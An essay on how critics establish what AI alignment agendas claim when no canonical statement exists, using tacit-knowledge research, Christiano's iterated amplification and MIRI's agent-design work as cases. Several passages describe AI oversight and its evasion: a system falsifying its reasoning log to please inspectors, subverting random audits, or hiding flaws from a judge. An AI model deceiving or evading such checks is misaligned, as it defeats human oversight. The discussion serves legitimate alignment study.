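# Alignment agendas without a canonical statement: how critics find out what an agenda claims

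## What a canonical statement is, and what critics lack without one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want, even when the systems become more capable than those people. Researchers disagree about what makes this hard and have organised their work around competing research agendas. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, an index page on the web forum where many of these agendas appeared, describes them as laying out the areas that people work on or think others should work on. That description is too loose for a critic, because nobody can refute a list of areas. For the purposes of criticism, a research agenda is a set of linked claims about what the alignment problem is, which work would help solve it, and why that work would succeed.

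Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, is one example. People who propose it as a route to alignment usually start from the claim that a system could pass every behavioural test and still pursue something its developers do not want. Tools for reading the network's internal computations might expose such a system. The proposal also depends on those tools continuing to work as systems grow more capable. People who agree on everything else often disagree about this, and some expect that humans will be unable to read the internals of a system whose abilities exceed their own. Before attacking the agenda, a critic has to know whether its proponents (the people who originated it, or who work on it and defend it) believe the tools will keep working, and on what grounds.

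Critics often can't find a journal article that states what an agenda claims. Most agendas concerned systems that did not yet exist, so no experiment could decide between them, and the disputes were about assumptions, such as how far evidence from present models carries over to much stronger ones. Machine-learning journals had little room for such arguments, while forums had plenty and brought objections quickly. Proponents posted half-formed ideas, defended them in the comments, gave talks, and changed their minds.

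In mid-2024, the LessWrong index included agendas that their own proponents had set out in more than one post. Stuart Armstrong posted a "Research Agenda v0.9" in June 2019 and an "Ultra-simplified research agenda" that November. Vanessa Kosoy posted a learning-theoretic agenda in July 2018 and a status report on it in April 2023, listed as a 55-minute read. In other entries, people tried to work out what somebody else's agenda was, including the highest-scoring entry on the index, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from August 2022. In June 2023 a user asked whether anyone had a full-time job reading and understanding the most promising formal work in the field, and the index showed two comments on the question.

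### Four properties, and four ways to miss

These readers lacked a canonical statement, a single text that sets out an agenda's claims. It has to be public, current, complete enough to criticise, and accepted by the agenda's proponents as the text critics should address. An invented case shows why each property matters.

Suppose a researcher, Ada, wants developers to train AI systems to log their reasons for every action in plain language, and wants people to inspect the logs. She thinks hidden reasoning is the main danger, and that a system trained this way would gain nothing by falsifying its log. Ben thinks she is wrong and wants to explain why.

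If Ada's only full write-up of her agenda is a document she has shared with a dozen colleagues, Ben, a critic outside that group, has to work from the gist he heard at a workshop. He publishes an objection, and one of the colleagues replies that the document deals with it. That may be true, but Ben can't answer the reply, and readers can't check it, without seeing the document.

Suppose Ada publishes two pages in which she says only that training will make the logs honest, without saying how. Ben supplies the most plausible method he can think of and shows that it would teach a system to write whatever inspectors like to read. Ada replies that she never had that method in mind. Ben has refuted a proposal that nobody made, but he could hardly have done better when her two pages didn't describe a method.

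Ben then finds Ada's old thesis, which describes the method in full, and criticizes it in detail. Ada gave up that method two years ago, in a comment deep in a thread. Her colleagues all know this, but Ben doesn't, and he couldn't have learned it from the thesis.

Ben's last attempt starts from a long, recent, public explanation of log-keeping by a student who admires Ada's work. People in the field call this kind of summary, which reorganises scattered material into explicit claims, a distillation. Ben refutes it, and Ada says the student misread her. She had never accepted or rejected the summary before, so Ben cannot tell whether he found an error in the agenda or one the student introduced. An onlooker might also wonder whether Ada would have disowned the summary if Ben's objection had been weaker.

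Ben's reasoning may be faultless all four times, and still nobody learns whether log-keeping would work.

Ada's position has some merit. A complete statement takes months to write, and views change in the meantime, so a fuller statement goes out of date sooner. A proponent who declines to issue a definitive version may just be honest about not having one. This defence works well for an idea that three people are exploring, but it weakens as the agenda attracts funding and staff, because people are then staking money and careers on claims that nobody has stated precisely enough to be shown false.

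### What stays off the page

Even a willing proponent leaves things out, and the remedy depends on why. Withheld knowledge is what a proponent has written down, or could write down, but deliberately keeps private. It comes out only if someone decides to disclose it. Unwritten knowledge is what a proponent could write down but hasn't, because they lack time or reward or don't realise that readers need it. Good questions and a month free to write can draw out much of it. Tacit knowledge is what a person knows or can do but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Asking for a longer document does little to uncover it, since the author would not know what to add. The critic may have to talk with the proponent at length or work beside them.

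The word "tacit" in this sense comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million, usually without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical study of later work on the idea, points out that the slogan is ambiguous. It might mean that we cannot tell everything at once, or that some of what we know can never be put into words. This matters to someone assessing an agenda, because they can wait for a proponent who has not yet found the words, but would have to take on trust any reasons that can never be put into words.

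The sociologist Harry Collins carried out the best-known test of the idea in a laboratory setting. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure (TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric"). A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first operated one in early 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of secrecy. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking at each one for the names of others. He checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, grant applications, and citations of the original papers, and found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The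 laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is always enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which let them appear open. But the laboratories with working lasers often did not know what mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British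 group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins gives a simpler example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A laser builder with only a circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance is too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

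In the 1974 study, every laboratory that passed the skill on had already built a working laser. Collins twice heard of people who failed to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one. An outsider's distillation of an agenda might likewise include every published claim and still miss something essential.

It is unclear how far the comparison applies to alignment agendas. Collins warned that his physicists were untypical and probably suited his thesis unusually well, and he did not say that building the laser from written sources was impossible. He meant the argument to cover theory too, since even solving an equation takes unspoken know-how about when two x's mean the same thing. But he studied experimenters because he did not know how to observe the process in theoretical work, and most of what critics want from alignment agendas is theory. A critic also has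 an easier task than a builder, because the critic only needs to know what the agenda claims. However, critics have no test of their understanding comparable to that of the physicists, who knew they had understood when the laser fired. The nearest substitute is the proponent's confirmation that the critic's reading is what they meant.

### Gaps with no deep reason behind them

Collins later decided that he had been treating different things as one, and in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. He sums up the division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as with riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but judging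 whether an imperfect loaf is good enough depends on what bakers and their customers will accept. Collins sees no way of making this kind explicit by building on what we know now. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It stays tacit because someone is keeping a secret, or because they do not realise what the other person needs to hear, a case Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People can make this kind explicit, at least a bit at a time.

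Collins thus uses "tacit" broadly, to include much that is merely withheld or unwritten. Looking back, he judged that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational, so a good part of the 1974 result concerned things that somebody could have written down. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gave it, because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is.

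It is also the kind that critics of an agenda can do the most about. Somatic knowledge hardly matters in an argument about AI, though collective knowledge may, for instance when a small group shares an unspoken sense of which failures are serious. But many of the gaps in Ada's two pages could have ordinary causes.

She might be concealing the technique that makes her logs honest because it might also make systems more capable.

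She might misjudge what Ben needs explained. His only question is why a system would not lie in its log, but everyone in her office settled that years ago, so she gives it one sentence and spends the rest of her space on the format of the entries.

Or she might not notice what she is relying on. Every system she has tested might have been too weak to plan more than a few steps ahead, and much of her confidence might rest on this without her realising it. In an earlier list, Collins (2001) calls the experimental version of this "unrecognized knowledge". An experimenter does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them remarking on it. The paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, is about measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A Moscow group first reported its results some twenty years before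 anyone in the West could match them. A Glasgow team did so in 1999, after members of the two groups had worked in each other's laboratories.

"Knowledge" may be the wrong word for this. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses builders who copied a short lead from a working laser without knowing why it had to be short, and doubts that they knew anything about the lead at all. The doubt applies more strongly to Ada, who has produced nothing comparable to a working laser. What she has failed to notice could be an insight she cannot yet state or an assumption nobody has tested. She cannot tell which until someone puts it into words, so the critic's questions may help her as much as they help him.

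All these gaps look alike to Ben, who sees only that a step is missing. Collins makes the same point about tacit knowledge in general. Whatever kind it is, a person who lacks it has to go to someone who has it. If Ben guesses wrong about why the step is missing, he will send patient questions to someone who is keeping a secret, or accuse someone who is merely busy of secrecy.

### Five questions to put to an agenda

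Anyone trying to establish what an agenda claims can begin with five questions.

1. Where can a reader find the agenda? It may be in a paper, a post, a comment under somebody else's post, a recorded talk, or a document that only colleagues have seen.
2. Who wrote the statement? A proponent may have, or an outsider may have written a distillation. Failing both, a critic may have had to produce a reconstruction, meaning their own best version of the agenda, made without anyone's endorsement.
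3. Who endorsed it, and how much of it? A proponent can approve a whole summary, correct two paragraphs and pass over the rest, or never reply. What each of these entitles a critic to assume is a question of authority, and proponents of one agenda may answer it differently.
4. Which version is it? A date helps. So does being able to read the earlier versions, which depends on the form of document the authors chose.
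5. What stayed unwritten, and was the reason secrecy, lack of time, or something that the proponent could not put into words? This is the hardest of the five to answer, because a text rarely shows its own gaps. The evidence tends to turn up elsewhere, in a comment where a proponent corrects a reader, or in a remark years later that everyone involved had always taken some step for granted.

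## Iterated amplification: a FAQ by an outsider, corrected by the author

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for building AI assistants that are as capable as any rival system and still try to help the people who use them. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen reported that many people considered it the most complete agenda in AI safety, and that people who didn't work on it were often confused about what it was. Christiano, then at OpenAI, had written a great deal about it, but there was no canonical statement. Critics learned what the agenda claimed mostly by telling him how they interpreted it and hearing which interpretations he rejected.

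### How the proposal works

People can usually tell whether a simple assistant has done its job, but they can't judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. If such a system learns from their ratings, it might learn to produce work that merely looks good. Christiano wanted to raise an assistant's abilities in small steps. At each step, a stronger system that the developers already had reason to trust would judge the assistant's work.

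Alex Zhu, writing as zhukeepa, posted *Paul's research agenda FAQ* on LessWrong in July 2018 and explained the steps in it. The developers start with an assistant too limited to do anything dangerous without their noticing. Zhu's example is a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia but gets only a short time to think. They train it to seek approval, so that it chooses each action to get a high rating, something like the score out of five a person would give on seeing that action. Christiano argued that this takes little knowledge of human values, because even a crude picture of people is enough to predict that they would object to an attempt to kill or manipulate them.

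The developers then amplify the assistant by running many copies of it as a team. One copy splits a hard task into parts, hands the parts to other copies and combines their results. The team is slow and expensive, but it can do things that a single copy can't.

To get the speed back, the developers train a new assistant on the team's work. Christiano calls this distillation, in the machine-learning sense rather than the sense of a summary. The new assistant learns partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and the team scores them. It is stronger than the old assistant but weaker than the team. In Nguyen's notation, amplification takes a system from ability X to X + a, and distillation brings it down to X + a − d, so a round improves the assistant only if a is larger than d.

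Because the team is still stronger than the new assistant, it can audit the assistant's work. The developers also train the assistant to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for. A thorough inspection takes too much effort to do every time, so the team inspects at random and penalises any sign of subversion very heavily. Zhu compares this to a tax audit. If the team inspects one action in a hundred and never misses a deception, an assistant that cares about its expected reward will stay honest as long as the penalty is more than 99 times what it could gain by deceiving.

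To never miss a deception, the team would need an account of the assistant's reasoning that they could follow and that matched the reasoning that actually took place. Zhu admitted that nothing guaranteed the match. Producing accounts that anyone could follow was itself a major open problem, and it was the part of the agenda that Christiano was working on most at the time.

Copies of the new assistant form the next team, and the cycle repeats. Small distortions could add up over many rounds, so Christiano hoped to preserve what he called corrigibility, which Zhu describes as trying to help while being extremely cautious about whether one is really helping. A corrigible assistant asks when it is unsure. Christiano intuitively thought that systems would learn corrigibility easily, and that a system with some of it would try to become more corrigible. He accepted that he might be wrong, in which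 case he would be far more pessimistic about the entire agenda.

### Where readers had to look

Most of Christiano's writing on the proposal was on his personal blog, but Zhu sent readers to a summary by Ajeya Cotra for an introduction. For discussion, he sent them to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jessica Taylor, several LessWrong threads and Wei Dai's comments on the blog. These exchanges were so numerous that in 2018 Issa Rice compiled one index of Christiano's discussions with Dai and another of his discussions with Yudkowsky. Both indexes are on the reading list in the EA Forum entry on Christiano.

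LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page lists eight forum posts from the four months before the FAQ. Christiano wrote only one of them, which offered a prize for probable problems with his approach. The others included a link to Cotra's summary, a set of objections by Stuart Armstrong and a post called "My confusions with Paul's Agenda". Christiano began a LessWrong series on the agenda in November 2018, after the FAQ came out, and it included some old blog posts.

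### Yudkowsky argues with his own reading

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had talked with Christiano at length more than once before writing down his objections in March 2018. He published them that May, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He warned readers that he was criticising "my own, potentially straw misunderstanding" of what Christiano might be advocating.

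Yudkowsky was also unhappy with how he had to find out what the scheme was. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would give an answer that resolved it but seemed to make another one worse. Yudkowsky could not see a single version of the scheme in which all the answers held. A conversation was unlikely to settle this, because each reply covered one point and he had to put the whole together himself.

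One of Yudkowsky's objections was that good intentions might not carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the room orders dinner, the person inside cannot express their own tastes. Christiano had once described to him a huge team of people who each live for a single day and pass work to one another, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and doubted that its members' kindness would influence what it did. Christiano replied that he had never relied on well-meaning parts making a well-meaning whole. He thought misaligned behaviour came from specific pressures in training, and he planned to start with weak systems free of those pressures and combine them without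 adding any.

Yudkowsky also misread the plan on exact imitation of a human, the idea that interested him most. If developers reward a system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but they may never notice that it also sends out hidden phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would have no hidden extras, and Yudkowsky said that this kind of thinking was why Christiano's work continued to excite him. He then spent several paragraphs on how quickly the protection would disappear if the copy were inexact.

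Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he thought it implausible and was not counting on it. He was relying on a stronger overseer with some insight into the weaker system's reasoning, and on a search for the situations where that system would behave worst. Yudkowsky had found a real weakness in a plan that Christiano was not proposing. Zhu later wrote in the FAQ that many people had a similar picture of the agenda, in which developers amplify a trusted assistant, imitate the result and repeat, without inspecting the new assistant's reasoning or testing it for rare failures.

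The exchange was still useful. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". But he wasn't sure how hard Yudkowsky expected the problems to be. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he didn't clearly understand why.

### The FAQ and its endorsement

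Zhu admired the agenda but had been very confused by it. He compared notes with other confused people and asked Christiano for clarification many times before publishing. He described the result as his own view of Christiano's views, and said it was neither an introduction nor an airtight defence.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he did not want to "invest huge amounts arguing with this" until he knew how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ, or at least whether Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had located their disagreement. He offered only a short guess at what that disagreement was. This was sensible, since he had just published a long critique that was partly about a plan Christiano didn't hold.

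Zhu then added a note near the top saying that Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. Christiano had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. The FAQ was now an endorsed summary, meaning an account by someone else that the proponent has publicly accepted as fair.

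The errors are the more instructive part of the note because Zhu was a sympathetic reader who had repeatedly consulted Christiano directly. A critic who worked only from the blog would probably have made more errors, with nobody to point them out. Zhu didn't say what the errors were, so later readers could not check whether they had made the same ones.

Another commenter, who had followed the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. Any progress seemed to come mostly from Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations. The commenter expected this to be slow, because an agenda has many more wrong readings than right ones and each veto removes only one. The commenter asked why the two men hadn't sat down together for a weekend. A reply pointed out that this might be quicker for them but would leave everyone else unable to see their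 reasoning.

Even with the endorsement, readers checked the FAQ against Christiano's other writing. Zhu had said that the assistants would "substantially assist" humans. One reader objected that Christiano wanted much more than that, because his goal was aligned systems at least 90% as efficient as their unaligned competitors. Zhu does name competitiveness as a goal in the FAQ's first answer, so the complaint was mostly about emphasis. But Zhu hadn't included the 90% figure, which gives critics a specific claim to attack.

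### What "HCH" stood for

Readers had particular trouble with HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano used the term for an idealised version of amplification that nobody could build. He defined it on his blog in January 2016 and reposted the definition on LessWrong in November 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. Arbital has a second version with slightly different wording, also titled *Humans consulting HCH*.

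The definition starts with a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine himself. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Zhu pictured an infinite tree of people in boxes, each of whom can split a question into smaller ones, pass them down and receive the answers immediately. Christiano offered the setup with Hugh as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would conclude if they could think for as long as they liked.

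In weak HCH, questions go down the tree and answers come up. In strong HCH, the people can also talk to one another directly and read and write in a shared memory. Most readers took "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Zhu warned, in a parenthesis halfway through the FAQ, that Christiano now always meant the strong one.

The difference matters for the FAQ's question about how the HCH of a person who knows no calculus would work out how to build a rocket. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more. Calculating its final speed means adding up a continuous change, which is what calculus is for. Suppose Hugh knows only arithmetic and each copy of him works for one day.

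In weak HCH, Hugh might ask one copy how much fuel the rocket needs and another what path it should take. Both copies need calculus but don't know it, so each asks further copies for help. The copies working on the fuel can't see what those working on the path have found, so the two groups have to invent calculus separately. In the comments on Christiano's definition, LessWrong user Vaniver made the same point about mathematical proofs, saying that a tree of this kind might prove the same lemma thousands of times. If one branch did succeed, its answer would go up to a Hugh who had never heard of the subject and had at most a day to make sense of it.

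Hugh can partly get around this by writing his notes into a question, so that the copy who receives it can carry on where he stopped. Zhu used this kind of relay to argue that even weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy the size of America's. But the notes for a rocket would soon be longer than anyone could read in a day. Zhu thought the rocket would be difficult for weak HCH on its own, but did not say it was impossible.

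In strong HCH, the copies share something like a library. One copy works out a rule for adding up a changing quantity, another checks it, and a third files it with a worked example. The copies working on the fuel and those working on the path can then look up the same entry. Each copy's work remains available after its day ends, and no single copy has to master calculus. Zhu compared the copies to ants in a colony, though he was still somewhat confused about the details and wanted someone to work them out.

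A critic who used the rocket against "HCH" while thinking of the weak version would therefore have a good argument against something Christiano no longer meant. This mistake would be easy to make, because the basic definition doesn't mention a shared memory.

But the library answers only part of the objection. Yudkowsky had raised a similar question in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, asking how copies who could learn algebra within their day would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that takes a real understanding of calculus. He worried that they would carry out steps they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. A library helps such copies reach the answer without helping them judge it. A copy who applies a rule from the library can't tell whether the finished rocket will carry a satellite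 or a warhead, so that copy's good intentions don't restrain the design.

Strong HCH may even make this worse. Zhu noted that it can carry out any computation, and nothing in the definition excludes the computations of a dangerous AI. He listed as one of the agenda's open problems whether people could divide up every task without in effect building an artificial general intelligence out of "human transistors". On safety, then, the objection still applied to the version Christiano meant.

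Christiano was optimistic about what the copies could achieve. Under the reposted definition, a user called cousin_it asked about a tree ten levels deep in which each person has one day and can put ten questions to the level below. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the people in the tree could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if they could pass one another pointers to earlier work. He added that most people were less hopeful. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do all day. Christiano did not reply in the thread. Meanwhile, Ought, a research organisation, was collecting evidence on how well real people can break tasks down like this.

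Zhu's explanation of HCH left other things unclear. He told readers to picture a corrigible assistant in each box instead of a human, even though HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and he admitted he was confused about how HCH related to the systems developers would actually train. But the FAQ did give people a definition to check claims against. In 2019 a researcher told another forum user that weak HCH didn't branch like a tree. The user pointed to Zhu's definition, and the researcher compared it with Christiano's original post, agreed with Zhu and corrected the answer.

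### Confusion after the FAQ

Wei Dai had been questioning Christiano about the agenda since before the FAQ. In 2019 Dai published a *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification). Most of its eleven entries explained what Christiano meant by a word or phrase.

| Term | What a reader might assume | What Christiano meant, according to Dai |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The whole problem of making AI safe | The narrower problem of building AI that tries to do what people want |
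| Preferences | What people say or choose now | What they would want after long reflection, with good help |
| Distil | Imitate the team | Mainly reinforcement learning |
| Strategy stealing | Copying a rival's strategy | Finding a strategy that gains as much influence as the rival's |

Some of the terms had changed meaning. Christiano had once used "short-term preferences" and "narrow preferences" interchangeably but had since stopped. He had originally used "act-based" to describe an AI that does what a person would do, but by this time the term usually meant something that Dai no longer found particularly act-based. A reader who had learned these terms from an old blog post would misunderstand them in a newer one.

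Dai explained in the comments that he had been losing track of the discussions and falling back into confusions that somebody had already cleared up. When he read one of Christiano's latest clarifications, he felt strongly that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but he couldn't remember when. He also found it awkward to summarise a debate he was part of, and listing points already settled avoided most of this. He warned that he might still be wrong about some of those points.

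His readers were confused about other points. One quoted older posts in which Christiano preferred a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and asked whether he had changed his mind about distillation. Another kept changing their mind about why anyone should expect the finished system to be safe. The reason might be that the process starts from safe human behaviour, that corrigibility tends to grow, that there are techniques for preventing rare disasters, or something else. More than a year earlier, Zhu had written in the FAQ that most of the assurance came from the overseer's rewards and questioning, and that imitation mainly served to get the new assistant started, but the reader still couldn't tell which of these reasons the argument depended on.

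A note on Issawiki's *Stupid questions* records a simpler case. Its writer wondered why developers wouldn't stop after one round and use the human-level AI they had by then. The answer was that the first round doesn't produce a human-level AI, and the writer blamed the mistake on a confusing write-up.

Nguyen began studying the agenda in the summer of 2019 with no background in AI safety, computer science or machine learning. She spent about four weeks on her account during a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and published it in August 2020 without updating it. She found Christiano's own posts hard to follow, and Cotra's summary clear but short on detail. She thought Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but didn't show how they fit into the agenda as a whole. This was partly intentional, because Zhu had written the FAQ for people who already knew the agenda and had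 misunderstood it.

Christiano reviewed the first third to half of her draft, and she printed his comments word for word beside the passages they corrected. She had written that the agenda aimed to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and he replied that it was meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. She had tied it to methods in which a system learns by playing against itself, and he said he wanted to compete with deep learning in general. She had also drawn on something he wrote in April 2018 to say that a corrigible system must be trying to do what its user wants. He replied that he didn't really think this was true, "though I may well have said it".

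Nguyen had reported what Christiano wrote, but Christiano no longer believed it, so reading more carefully would not have prevented that last error. One of the forum's curators found the account more useful with its mistakes left in than corrected, because the contrast showed where Nguyen's understanding differed from Christiano's. Zhu had corrected his drafts before publishing, so his readers never saw such a contrast.

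Christiano's comments stop before Nguyen reaches HCH, which she describes as a tree of humans who can pass pointers to one another. That is closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH, but she calls it simply HCH. Nguyen gave two different answers about what Christiano's silence meant. She warned that his comments didn't mean he endorsed any part of the document. But when a reader asked where to find his current views on corrigibility, she had no definite reference to offer, and one of her suggestions was to assume that he agreed with whatever he had left uncorrected in the part he read.

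Despite these gaps, at least one reader wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made the agenda comprehensible to them as a whole, when before they had understood only pieces. They also called it a major reason they later came to work on the agenda.

### What became of the agenda

Interest in iterated amplification peaked early. LessWrong lists 62 posts on the subject, of which 35 date from 2018 and 2019 and only five from 2023 or later. Christiano wrote 17 of the 62, the last in February 2019.

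Part of the reason may be a problem that Beth Barnes described in December 2020 in debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A system can present a long argument containing a mistake that no one involved can find. Amplification has an equivalent problem. A team may divide a question into parts, some of which its members don't know how to answer, and reach a wrong conclusion. From the outside, this can look just like a team that divided the question well unless someone checks the entire tree, which nobody can do with a billion copies at work. A forum reader later asked whether this was the main reason research interest had fallen so much.

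Christiano had also moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, when he appeared on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He was still explaining that by alignment he meant an AI that is trying to do what you want, the first item on Dai's list. The centre's report on how to get an AI to disclose what it knows contained a counterexample to both amplification and debate, and one reader was surprised enough to write a post about it in August 2022.

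In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is relatively optimistic about iterated amplification, but expects it to share subproblems with other important work even if it turns out not to be the answer. People have kept using some of the material, and a forum comment linked to Dai's list as recently as February 2026. LessWrong's short definition of the agenda, from July 2020, describes an approach "spearheaded by Paul Christiano" but doesn't mention that he had stopped posting about it there more than a year earlier.

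## MIRI's agent design research: several rival arguments, then private work

Christiano could settle a dispute about what iterated amplification meant by saying what he meant. Nobody could easily do the same for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, because its researchers gave different reasons for doing the same work. That work, called "highly reliable agent designs", consisted largely of mathematical problems about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Critics could read the problems, which MIRI published, but had far more trouble finding out why solving them would make AI safe.

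### Goertzel builds the argument he could not find

Critics had complained about a missing argument before MIRI took up this research. The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mostly explained the dangers of AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was one of its advisers and had earlier held the title of director of research while the institute helped fund his own AI project.

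In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed a belief he kept meeting among the institute's staff and supporters, that anyone who built an advanced AI without a provably harmless design would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics, but had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for this belief, so "one basically has to construct it oneself". He promised to revise the post if somebody sent him a link to such an argument.

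He built it from four premises. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them. An AI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it. Unless that AI started from a provably friendly design, it would very likely end up with no respect for people's right to exist.

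Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but was much less convinced by the other three. He stressed that he was not quoting anyone and had put the argument together from things he had heard and read. So if a supporter of the institute replied that the argument never needed one of the four premises, Goertzel had no text to show otherwise.

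### The published problems

In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and made technical research its main activity. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, developers needed theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined. An "agent" here is any system that forms beliefs and acts on them to achieve goals.

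Logical uncertainty was one of the main problems. Standard models of an ideal reasoner assume that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does. A computer can contain all the rules of arithmetic and still lack the time to factor a thousand-digit number. MIRI wanted a principled way for a system to assign probabilities to such facts before working them out.

In decision theory, MIRI studied agents whose choices are tied to the choices of others. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each copy can be sure that the other will decide as it does, but the standard theories disagree about whether it should take this into account.

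Embedded agency covers a wider group of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A textbook agent is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions, as a chess player affects the game only by making moves. A real AI system runs on hardware that can break and that the system might alter, so it has to reason about itself as it would about any other physical object.

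None of these problems is about harm to people, so a reader needs a further argument to connect them with safety.

### A funder's review

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into assessing the research. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, four of which had been written up as papers. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, divided up the papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it related to safety. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

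Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It likened the output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. Even so, it was not confident that it fully understood the research, and it found few people clearly qualified to judge it.

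MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for. If MIRI was right, outsiders could learn little about the research from these unfavorable reviews or from any other ordinary review. Like Collins's laser builders, they would need long contact with the people who did the work. Open Philanthropy was already talking at length with MIRI's staff and saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

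The outside academics also never saw the result MIRI was proudest of, which was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for it to stay confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

### Dewey states the case for MIRI

MIRI did try to explain its reasons. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to an account of the key motivations for the work by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher. Taylor's account followed a post on why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research.

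Later that year Dewey published his own assessment. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research, partly in conversation with MIRI. Most of the results persuaded nobody at Open Philanthropy and did not seem to capture MIRI's views either, so Dewey fell back on a simpler case:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems there will come a point after which people can't intervene.
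2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Designers should therefore understand deeply what they are doing, starting with such an account.
5. The case does not depend on any particular failure. It depends on the value of basic understanding against problems that nobody has foreseen.

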